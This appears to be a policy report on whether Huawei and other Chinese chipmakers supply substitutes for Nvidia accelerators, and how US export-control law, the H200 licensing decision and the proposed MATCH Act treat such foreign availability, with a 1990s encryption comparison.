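Huawei is trying to reduce this power use. In a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, new optical parts are meant to save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. That would be enough to run almost four Blackwell racks, which suggests how much power the older optical links need. Nvidia claims that Rubin, too, is more efficient, doing 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. High electricity use matters much less to an army, or to a government willing to pay for independence, than to a company that has to make a profit from its data centre.

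### Software, training and use

The same chip can perform very differently with different software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test on one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell racks, in which changing the program that ran the models raised each chip's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (pieces of words) a second. A chip with poor software can therefore perform much worse than its specifications suggest.

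Most AI developers learned to program accelerators with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This was one failure, on chips older than the Ascend 950, and Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascends. Still, DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers, so most other companies would probably have found it at least as hard.

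The software has improved since then. In September 2026 DeepSeek released tools that let programmers use the same commands for Nvidia and Ascend chips, although they still have to test and tune each model. The 950 also supports a style of programming that CUDA relies on. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, argues that software was always the main obstacle and that leading laboratories now depend much less on CUDA than they did two years ago. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's published code gives the claim some support.

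Leading Chinese companies still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run them, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes the same division. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them.

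This behaviour is better evidence of quality than a chip's specifications. Chinese companies have political reasons to choose Huawei, and they cannot count on getting more Nvidia chips. If they still save their Nvidia chips for training, they probably find those chips better for it. An assessor could reasonably find the 950DT comparable to the H200 for running models, but that finding would be much harder to reach for training. No Chinese chip is comparable to the B300 or Rubin for either use.

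### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, puts Huawei's shipments at 812,000 and those of all Chinese companies at about 1.64 million, including 265,000 from Alibaba's chip company T-Head and 116,000 each from Cambricon and Kunlunxin. TrendForce expected Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026. If that rate applied to all 1.64 million chips, shipments in 2026 would total about 3 million.

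For Huawei alone, Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. An earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, gave a plan for up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon). That is enough for about 800,000 chips, because the 910C and the 950 each contain two processing dies.

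The figure of 1.5 million may be too high. Half of those chips would be 950PRs, but Xu said in the autumn that few 950PRs had reached the market. He expected large deliveries of 950DT systems to begin only around the end of the year.

Huawei's expected revenue also supports the rough size of Epoch AI's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. At early-2026 prices of about 60,000 yuan for a 950PR and 90,000 for a 910C, the numbers of those two chips in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion, and the expensive 950DTs would add to that. Huawei's forecast may have been cautious, and large customers may get discounts, so the comparison is weaker support for the exact number.

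Much of the earlier output relied on foreign-made parts. A teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company in 2024, in breach of American controls. The 800,000 chips of 2025 drew on foreign stocks that Huawei can use only once, so an assessor would be wrong to take them as proof of a continuing Chinese supply.

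### Memory, yield and wafers

Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Huawei will probably use up its share during 2026. After that, it will depend on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, and on smugglers.

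Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by dividing the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the company could get from each source by the amount each chip needs. It attributed 430,000 910Cs to the stockpile and to HBM smuggled in 2025, and 240,000 950DTs to HBM from CXMT and XMC. Another 80,000 950DTs would use HBM smuggled in 2026. The last figure is very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung memory.

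The remaining 750,000 chips are 950PRs. Xu called their memory a low-cost kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. On these figures, only 16 per cent of Huawei's chips in 2026 would contain Chinese HBM.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 70 per cent as competitors grow. On those assumptions, Huawei would have roughly four times as much Chinese HBM for its 2027 chips as for its 2026 ones. The 2027 supply would be enough for about 900,000 of the smaller 950DTs, which have 96 GB each, or about 300,000 Ascend 960s, which are to have 288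 GB each.

Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei, but not enough to catch Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its computing output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Yield limits how many processors Huawei can make. Huawei reduced the area of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At an estimated 0.14 defects per square centimetre for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, about 57 per cent of the smaller dies would be usable, compared with 39 per cent of the larger ones. SMIC also fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Rubin, so Huawei needs roughly twice the silicon for the same number.

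The number of wafers seems less of a problem, at least in theory. A standard wafer fits about 140 of the 950's dies. If 57 per cent work, each wafer yields 80 good dies, enough for 40 chips. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then need about 27,000 wafers a year, or a little over 2,000 a month, which is not many for a large factory.

Yet the Huawei executive Richard Yu said in September 2026 that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand, and that phones and AI accelerators both needed them. Actual yields may be much lower, or phones and other companies' accelerators may take most of the capacity. If wafers or packaging run out before memory does, Epoch AI's figures for output from Chinese memory are an upper limit.

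### What 1.5 million chips amount to

Counting chips gives a 950PR the same weight as a more powerful Rubin. Epoch AI instead converts each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same arithmetic performance. The H100 performs 1.979 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so a 950, with 1 petaflop, counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares it in 16-bit arithmetic and counts it as about 0.79 of an H100.

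| Chip | Made in 2026 | H100s per chip | Total in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All three | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

Nvidia was to make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Epoch AI's most favourable estimate for Huawei is 6 per cent. Almost two-fifths of Huawei's total comes from the old 910Cs with foreign memory, a contribution it cannot repeat once the stock is gone.

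Arithmetic performance understates the usefulness of chips that mostly run models. The same 1.5 million chips have the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, which is between 5 and 6 per cent of Nvidia's output by that measure. Huawei does a little better on bandwidth than on arithmetic, but its gap with Nvidia is still very large.

The foreign availability test concerns only what China needs, so it is fairer to compare Huawei's output with Chinese demand than with the output of Nvidia, which supplies the whole world. Huawei falls short of Chinese demand too. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia alone would take 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, half of Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 production.

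If only military needs count, Huawei makes more than enough chips, provided that the armed forces get theirs first and the chips can do the work. If the armed forces wanted the computing power of 50,000 H100s, for example, they would need about 100,000 Ascend 950s, or a fifteenth of Huawei's estimated output for the year. But the companies that would train the military's models still want far more chips than Huawei can make.

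### Market share

Market share is the most quoted evidence that Huawei has replaced Nvidia in China. The research firm Bernstein, cited by ABC News, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025. It expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8 per cent in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50 per cent.

Other estimates show the same trend, but with different numbers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports TrendForce's figures for AI servers, which group all foreign suppliers together.

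| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, AI chips | Nvidia 40%, Huawei 40% | Nvidia 8%, Huawei 50% |
| Shipment count in Tom's Hardware | Nvidia 55%, Huawei 20% | – |
| TrendForce, AI servers | Foreign 34%, Chinese 66% | Foreign 21%, Chinese 79% |

The shipment count puts Nvidia's total in China at 2.2 million chips in 2025. That is almost half of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide, so the count probably includes many weaker products. The shares could also change if sales were measured in money instead of chips. For these reasons, Bernstein's forecast of 8 per cent is less certain than its precision suggests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share at zero in May 2026.

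In September 2026, Huawei's Xu said that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure but that, on Huawei's data, Ascend should already have passed it. He gave no figure or method. The claim is plausible because all the forecasts for 2026 point in the same direction. But 虎嗅网 reported that Xu also said Ascend was far from meeting Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more.

His two statements can both be true. In a hypothetical market, Chinese companies want 100,000 chips a year. In the first year, Nvidia sells them 40,000, Huawei 40,000 and smaller Chinese companies 20,000. The next year, Nvidia can sell only 6,000, Huawei still sells 40,000 and the smaller companies sell 30,000. Nvidia's share falls from 40 to 8 per cent and Huawei's rises from 40 to 53 per cent, much as in Bernstein's forecast, but Huawei has made no more chips than before and buyers are 24,000 short.

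Huawei's output is growing quickly, which explains part of its gain in market share, but China's total supply of accelerators may still have shrunk. By the shipment count, foreign companies sold about 2.4 million accelerators in China in 2025. Growth of 83 per cent would give Chinese companies about 1.4 million more to sell in 2026. If foreign sales almost disappeared, China would therefore get fewer new chips in 2026 than in 2025, even though Chinese companies would have nearly the whole market.

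Either Washington or Beijing can reduce Nvidia's sales in China. American controls first stopped most of those sales, and by the time Washington allowed some H200s, Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia reported that H200 sales under the new licences brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and that it had not sold all the chips the licences allowed. It also said it could hardly offer a competitive product that both governments would approve.

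China may still need those unsold H200s, since Beijing could be accepting a shortage now to build up its own industry. The foreign availability regulation, however, treats a lack of interest in buying from the West as a sign of sufficient supply. Xu argued that Chinese chips were less powerful than imported ones but that nobody could cut off their supply, according to ServerNews. A customer can reasonably prefer a secure supplier to one with better chips, but this preference does not make the chips comparable or the secure supply sufficient.

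### Unmet demand and smuggling

Buyers have trouble getting chips at stable prices, which indicates that Huawei and its Chinese competitors are not meeting demand. The 910C had sold out by August 2026, and Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Between early 2026 and September, the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and that of a 910C card from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, or by 60 per cent according to The Straits Times.

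Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) linked the price rises to the rising cost of HBM, which is scarce everywhere. The US memory maker Micron expects memory to stay in short supply beyond 2027, and even Nvidia is reducing the memory in a future chip. The price rises and Chinese companies' waits for accelerators may therefore reflect a worldwide shortage as well as export controls.

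ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already buys chips from Huawei and Cambricon, but in 2026 it doubled its order from the much smaller Iluvatar CoreX to 100,000 chips. According to 观察者网, Iluvatar supplied some chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance may want several suppliers as a precaution, but taking chips that Iluvatar needed suggests that it could not get enough elsewhere.

Smuggling is useful evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips because the buyers pay extra and risk losing their money. Several recent criminal cases suggest that some Chinese customers still want the chips enough to do so. However, The Straits Times described the quantities as modest, which could mean that enforcement works or that few buyers think the chips are worth the trouble. Many of the smuggled chips are also Nvidia's most advanced, which no Chinese company claims to match chip for chip. Demand for them is good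 evidence that Huawei has no substitute for the B300, but weaker evidence that it has none for the H200.

A smuggled Nvidia chip can weaken export controls, but it does not count as foreign availability because it is an American product, like the leaked copies of PGP in the 1990s.

Smuggling is better evidence about the quantity of Chinese memory available. In November 2026, Stan reported in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM for its accelerators, and that smugglers were bringing it in through Hong Kong using decoy processors. Huawei would have little reason to send customers looking for Korean HBM if it had enough Chinese memory.

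## How current US law and decisions treat foreign substitutes

Even if Nvidia could prove that Huawei makes enough chips as good as the H200, it probably couldn't force the US government to lift its controls. Congress repealed the law behind the foreign availability test in 2018, and the regulation that survived doesn't seem to cover AI accelerators. Officials and legislators can still consider Chinese products, but they decide how much weight to give them.

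### What Congress repealed and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now bases its controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which repealed nearly all of the Export Administration Act of 1979, including section 5(f), the source of the foreign availability test. A transition clause in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) kept the existing regulations in effect until the government changes or revokes them. Part 768 therefore remains in force, although BIS still cites two repealed sections as the authority for it.

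The new act refers to foreign products in several places. In its statement of policy, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective", and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific American interests. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) gave Congress a similar warning in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, adding that such controls may put American firms at a disadvantage. The policy statement gives exporters no right to a decision, though they can quote it in a letter to BIS.

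A more specific provision requires the Secretary to set up a process for determining whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The process must also include "a mechanism to address that disparity". This duty is wider than Part 768 in one respect, because it applies to any item controlled under the act, whatever the reason for the control.

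In other respects it is much weaker than the 1979 law. It sets no deadline, gives companies no right to file a claim and does not require the Secretary to lift the control. The Secretary can choose how to "address that disparity", for example by lifting the control or by persuading the foreign supplier's government to adopt the same one.

It also made that choice hard to challenge, because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act that companies normally use to sue an agency. If BIS had no assessment process for some kinds of items, an exporter could complain that BIS was neglecting its duty, but would struggle to get a judge to order BIS to create one.

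Congress was more explicit about "emerging and foundational technologies", meaning new or basic technologies that are essential to national security and not yet on certain control lists. Before controlling one, the government must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control might affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. The State Department must then propose the control to the relevant international group. If the group hasn't adopted it after three years, officials may decide whether the United States should keep the control on its own. Under the old test, officials could use an override to keep a control for only eighteen months while a foreign supply remained, but they can keep these controls indefinitely if they think national security warrants it.

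### Whether an exporter could file a claim

BIS gives each entry on its control list one or more reasons for control, and Part 768 applies only to the extent that the reason is national security. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the chip rule of October 2023, lists "regional stability" as the reason for controlling AI accelerators. On the ordinary reading, then, Nvidia can't file a foreign availability claim for the H200.

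The label is a little odd, because BIS explains in the same rule that it controls the chips to protect national security by limiting China's military modernisation. Nvidia's lawyers could argue that Part 768 therefore applies, since it covers items controlled for national security "purposes". BIS would presumably reply that "purposes" refers to the official reason for control. Its reading is probably the better one, since Part 768 elsewhere distinguishes national security controls from foreign policy controls and leaves the effect of foreign substitutes on the latter to a separate decision.

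A toolmaker is in a better position because BIS put its 2023 controls on advanced chipmaking tools under national security. An American company could therefore file a foreign availability claim for one of those tools, as SEMI did for etchers in 2014. If Lam Research showed that Chinese companies made enough comparable etchers to meet China's military needs, the Secretary would have to remove the national security control on that type of etcher unless the President overrode the finding.

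Even if Lam won its case, it might be unable to sell the etcher to the customers it wanted. BIS could refuse a licence for foreign policy reasons, and it has separate rules against supplying factories that make advanced chips. Several of the largest Chinese chipmakers are also on the Entity List. The claim would help most with sales to unlisted companies that make older chips. Those sales could be valuable, but they are less than a company might expect from winning.

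Companies can also raise foreign substitutes when BIS asks for comments on a rule. In 2023 a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls on basic American products would leave a gap for foreign products to fill, "including those made in China". BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and had tried to keep them as focused as possible, for example by replacing a broad control on everything containing advanced chips with additions to nine specific entries. The comment may have had some influence, but BIS didn't have to determine whether the Chinese products existed or were any good.

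### The decision to allow H200 sales

For AI accelerators, the foreign availability argument therefore succeeds only if officials accept it. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to ship advanced accelerators to China. That policy has since changed. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 and said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line.

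In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. Exporters had to meet security and supply requirements. They still needed a licence, which BIS could refuse, so the rule did not decontrol the chips.

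The choice of chip fits a foreign availability argument fairly well. Huawei was about to start selling the Ascend 950, which analysts would compare with the H200, but no Chinese company had anything like a Blackwell chip. However, a government that only wanted to sell older chips and keep the best ones at home would have made the same choice. Also, Huawei's best chip in December 2025 was still the 910C, which had two-thirds of the H200's memory bandwidth.

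The payment is harder to reconcile with the argument. If a control achieves nothing because the buyer has an equally good substitute, the government has no security reason to charge for relaxing it. If the sale would help the Chinese armed forces, the money doesn't make it safer. Trump called the payment a tariff, which may matter legally because the 2018 act forbids any fee for considering a licence application.

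Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial case in an Associated Press interview carried by ABC News. He said that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". He wanted the United States to protect its security but also to compete and "maximize our exports". This is partly a foreign availability argument, since it relies on strong Chinese suppliers. It is also an argument for winning customers back from them, which would make sense even if their chips were worse.

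But ABC News also quoted Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, who said that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. If so, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power instead of just taking a sale from Huawei.

The licensed exports could have added substantially to the computing power available to China's AI companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. If all of them had matched the H200, they would have had about as much computing power as the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

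But they might be redundant under Part 768's definition, because it counts only military needs and Huawei's output could cover a great deal of military use. The quantity argument for allowing H200 exports is therefore stronger under the formal test, which doesn't apply to the H200, than in the policy debate, where critics can count the whole industry's shortage.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s" so far.

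Much of the delay was on the Chinese side, where Beijing was steering companies towards domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. An H200 bound for a Chinese data centre therefore needed permission from both governments. He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China now believed it could supply itself.

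Beijing's restrictions make it hard to judge the results of the American decision. Low H200 sales don't show that the approvals were harmless, because Beijing could let in more of the chips later if domestic production fell short.

The approval process was much less open than a foreign availability assessment. BIS must announce an assessment in the Federal Register and publish the result, while the 2018 act normally keeps individual licences confidential. The public learned the number of approvals only when a congressional committee released it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, a senior official's preference partly influenced the approvals, where a formal assessment would have relied on evidence about substitutes.

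The administration kept its position after the figures came out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Some senators want to give officials less discretion. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries and forbid blanket approvals. Banks's office said in July that the act was part of the Senate's annual defence bill. The act would make the administration's existing ban on exporting the most advanced chips law for 18 months. On 5 December Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it.

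### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools that uses the foreign availability argument in reverse, treating the lack of a Chinese substitute as a reason to impose a control. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, described the aim as stopping adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools "that they cannot build themselves" from the United States or its partners.

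The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced, covers a tool or component if American officials determine that no "country of concern" makes a version of it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. These countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. American rules must also be able to reach the tool, but the bill defines this very broadly. A Dutch or Japanese machine would qualify if it contained any controlled American part, or a chip made with American technology.

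The table compares the bill with the ordinary foreign availability test.

| | Part 768 | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that count | Any outside US jurisdiction, including allied companies | Only those in countries of concern |
| Quality | Comparable to the controlled item | Comparable to the global market leader's product |
| Quantity | Enough for the country's military needs | "High volume", which the bill doesn't define |
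| Time for talks with supplier governments | Up to 18 months after an override | 150 days, plus up to 90 more |
| If the talks fail | The United States lifts its control | The United States extends its control to the allies' tools |

Suppose an American deposition tool has a good Japanese equivalent and a good Chinese one, but the Chinese company makes only ten a year. Under Part 768, the Japanese supply could be enough to lift the American control. The MATCH Act would instead treat that supply as a gap in controls to be closed. The Chinese tool would not help the exporter under the Act either, because ten a year is not high volume.

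The bill also refers to what countries of concern produce on the day it becomes law. On a literal reading, if a Chinese company reached high-volume production two years later, its type of tool would stay on the list. But the act would expire after five years, so Congress would have to revisit the subject to continue the controls.

For some tools, the comparison wouldn't matter. The bill covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay or other performance, including the NXT:1980i, which Dutch rules still let some Chinese companies buy. It also covers cryogenic etchers, which work at very low temperatures, equipment for depositing cobalt, and tools for making the vertical connections through a chip that high-bandwidth memory needs. It covers other tools in three main control-list entries unless officials exclude them. Five more years of progress at Aishengna would therefore not free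 ASML's immersion machines from control under the bill, although a Chinese supplier might support an argument for excluding a less specialised tool.

Substitutes matter even less under the bill's rules for particular factories. It would ban sales of any item subject to US export rules to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, to facilities connected with named companies such as Huawei and Hua Hong, and to Chinese toolmakers. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China would mostly be exempt. American and allied suppliers could not sell Aishengna a part even if it could easily buy that part from a Chinese supplier. Where no Chinese supplier exists, the ban could slow the development of the substitute itself.

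#### The 150 days and the ban on servicing

American officials would have to start negotiating with supplier countries as soon as the bill became law. After 60 days they would give Congress a list of the covered tools and factories, and after 90 days they would brief it on the talks. After 150 days they would have to certify that the allies had adopted equivalent controls, or name the ones that hadn't. The United States would then claim direct authority over the tools from the named countries, restrict the use of essential American components in those tools, or both.

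Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027, or until 28 August with the extension. The short deadline is partly meant to prevent stockpiling. To extend it, officials would have to tell Congress what they had done to stop China from buying extra machines during the delay. If a supplier country adopted the controls, the US could lift its own controls on that country's exports, but would reimpose them if the country later weakened its rules.

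The servicing rules could have an effect sooner than the rules on new sales. The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The United States would require a licence for such work at any covered factory and refuse to grant it. Chinese chipmakers already have hundreds of immersion machines, so they could keep producing chips for years under a sales ban alone. Without the manufacturer's engineers and software, those machines would probably break down more often and print less accurately.

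Service also counts in the ordinary foreign availability test. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a manufacturer's service staff in a country as evidence that its product is available there, and it considers maintainability when judging whether quality is comparable. Under the MATCH Act, withdrawing those staff would be a way to make foreign tools less available.

#### Dutch objections

The Netherlands has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic danger to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

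The Dutch objection to US rules is mainly about who decides. The cabinet says the Netherlands should determine for itself what Dutch companies export to China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said that allies should agree on restrictions through consultation. Neither argument depends on whether China can make a substitute for ASML's immersion machines.

American toolmakers have a different interest, since the bill would bring their foreign competitors under similar restrictions. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill's stated goal is to close the gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers and put American producers at a disadvantage. Closing those gaps would address the toolmakers' complaint about allied substitutes but would not restore their lost sales in China.

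#### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and supporters later attached it to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that, as of 8 December, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. He still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington for two days of talks, hoping to block the bill.

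### Discretion in 1996 and today

AI accelerators are in a similar position to encryption after 1996, when Executive Order 13026 exempted it from the foreign availability test. In both cases the Secretary of Commerce may consider foreign products but doesn't have to act on them. President Clinton had to exempt encryption openly, but BIS needed no such order in 2023, because labeling the chip controls "regional stability" put the chips outside Part 768. BIS probably didn't choose the label to avoid the test, since exporters had hardly used it for years.

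The Clinton and Trump administrations used their discretion in opposite ways. Clinton kept the encryption controls in 1996, although there were hundreds of foreign products and anyone could copy the software without limit. Trump relaxed the chip controls in December 2025, although Chinese companies couldn't get enough accelerators and the best Chinese one was weaker than the H200. At least on quantity, exporters had far stronger evidence in 1996, when they lost. When officials can decide how much weight to give availability, commercial interests, diplomacy and the government's view of the risk can easily outweigh it.

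The MATCH Act would reduce that discretion for chipmaking tools. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents this as the bill's main effect. That is true for immersion lithography, where officials could not cite a Chinese machine as grounds for an exception. For many ordinary etching and deposition tools, they would still judge what counts as "comparable" and "high volume". The bill also extends the 2018 act's limits on court challenges to these decisions. An American company could send officials strong evidence that a Chinese rival made the same etcher by the hundred, but it could not file a formal claim, and officials would have no deadline to answer.

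## Whether export controls create the substitutes

Under Part 768, an assessor looks at what foreign companies make and sell, regardless of why they started. The MATCH Act likewise refers to what Chinese companies produce on a given day. But customers who lose an American supplier buy elsewhere, and the new supplier can use the revenue to improve its products. Officials could therefore impose a control when no substitute exists and, a few years later, face one funded partly by the sales that the control diverted.

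To test whether an export control created substitutes, a researcher has to estimate how much foreign companies would have produced without it. A rise in their sales after the control is weak evidence on its own. Suppose Chinese companies' sales of a controlled tool grew by 10 per cent a year before the control and by 40 per cent a year afterwards, while growth in their sales of a similar but uncontrolled tool rose from 10 to 30 per cent. A general boom would explain 20 points of the increase, leaving at most 10 for the control. Records of individual companies are better evidence than these totals, because they show whether the companies that lost a supplier changed their behaviour more than the others did.

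### Brokat and the encryption advertisements

In September 1998 the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, a group of outside advisers to the Commerce Department, adopted a report on foreign competition, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted. Its members came from industry, universities, non-profit groups and law enforcement. They warned that simply counting foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' effects. They worried more that a foreign company would use its freedom to sell strong encryption as "leverage" to take over a whole line of business.

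Their example was Brokat, a German company founded only in 1994. It broke into internet banking because it offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, but encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Brokat still had its lead even though the United States had eased the restriction that helped create it, by allowing exports of strong encryption for financial transactions in 1997.

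The advisers also thought American companies were training their own competitors. To sell complete systems abroad, these companies arranged for foreign partners to add foreign-made encryption to American programs. German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies gained skills and business from such arrangements.

Uncertainty about licences also drove customers away. A foreign buyer might allow 30 days for bids and ask each bidder to promise it would get an export licence. American licences often took 90 days, and the FBI or the NSA might object. The German government could be just as slow, but German companies knew they would get the licence, so they could promise delivery.

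Foreign companies used the controls in their advertising. JCP, a British company, called American export versions "crippled", and SSH of Finland listed its freedom from American restrictions among six reasons to buy its software. Utimaco in Germany guaranteed that no government required it to hand over keys. In January 1999 an Indian defence research agency warned that American limits made the exported products too weak to rely on, and another Indian agency replied that it might require banks to buy security software from Indian companies.

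Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a product called WebSecure to give 128-bit encryption to browsers that American rules had limited to 40 bits. There would have been little reason to make it without those rules, so the controls almost certainly created add-ons of this kind. The product's purpose is better evidence of this than an advertisement, which shows only what a seller hopes will persuade customers.

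It is much less certain that the controls led to the hundreds of other foreign products. The American controls were older than the surveys, so nobody had a count of foreign products from before the controls. As a rough comparison, the number of foreign products on the survey's list rose by 93 per cent between May 1994 and December 1997, while the number of American ones rose by 128 per cent. Demand for encryption was evidently growing everywhere, and the controls were probably not the main reason for the foreign growth. The advisers expected many foreign buyers, especially those under government influence, to prefer a domestic supplier with or without controls.

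### What happened to Chinese companies after American controls

The best causal study of Chinese companies looks at an earlier control. In 2007, BIS restricted exports to China of certain dual-use products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

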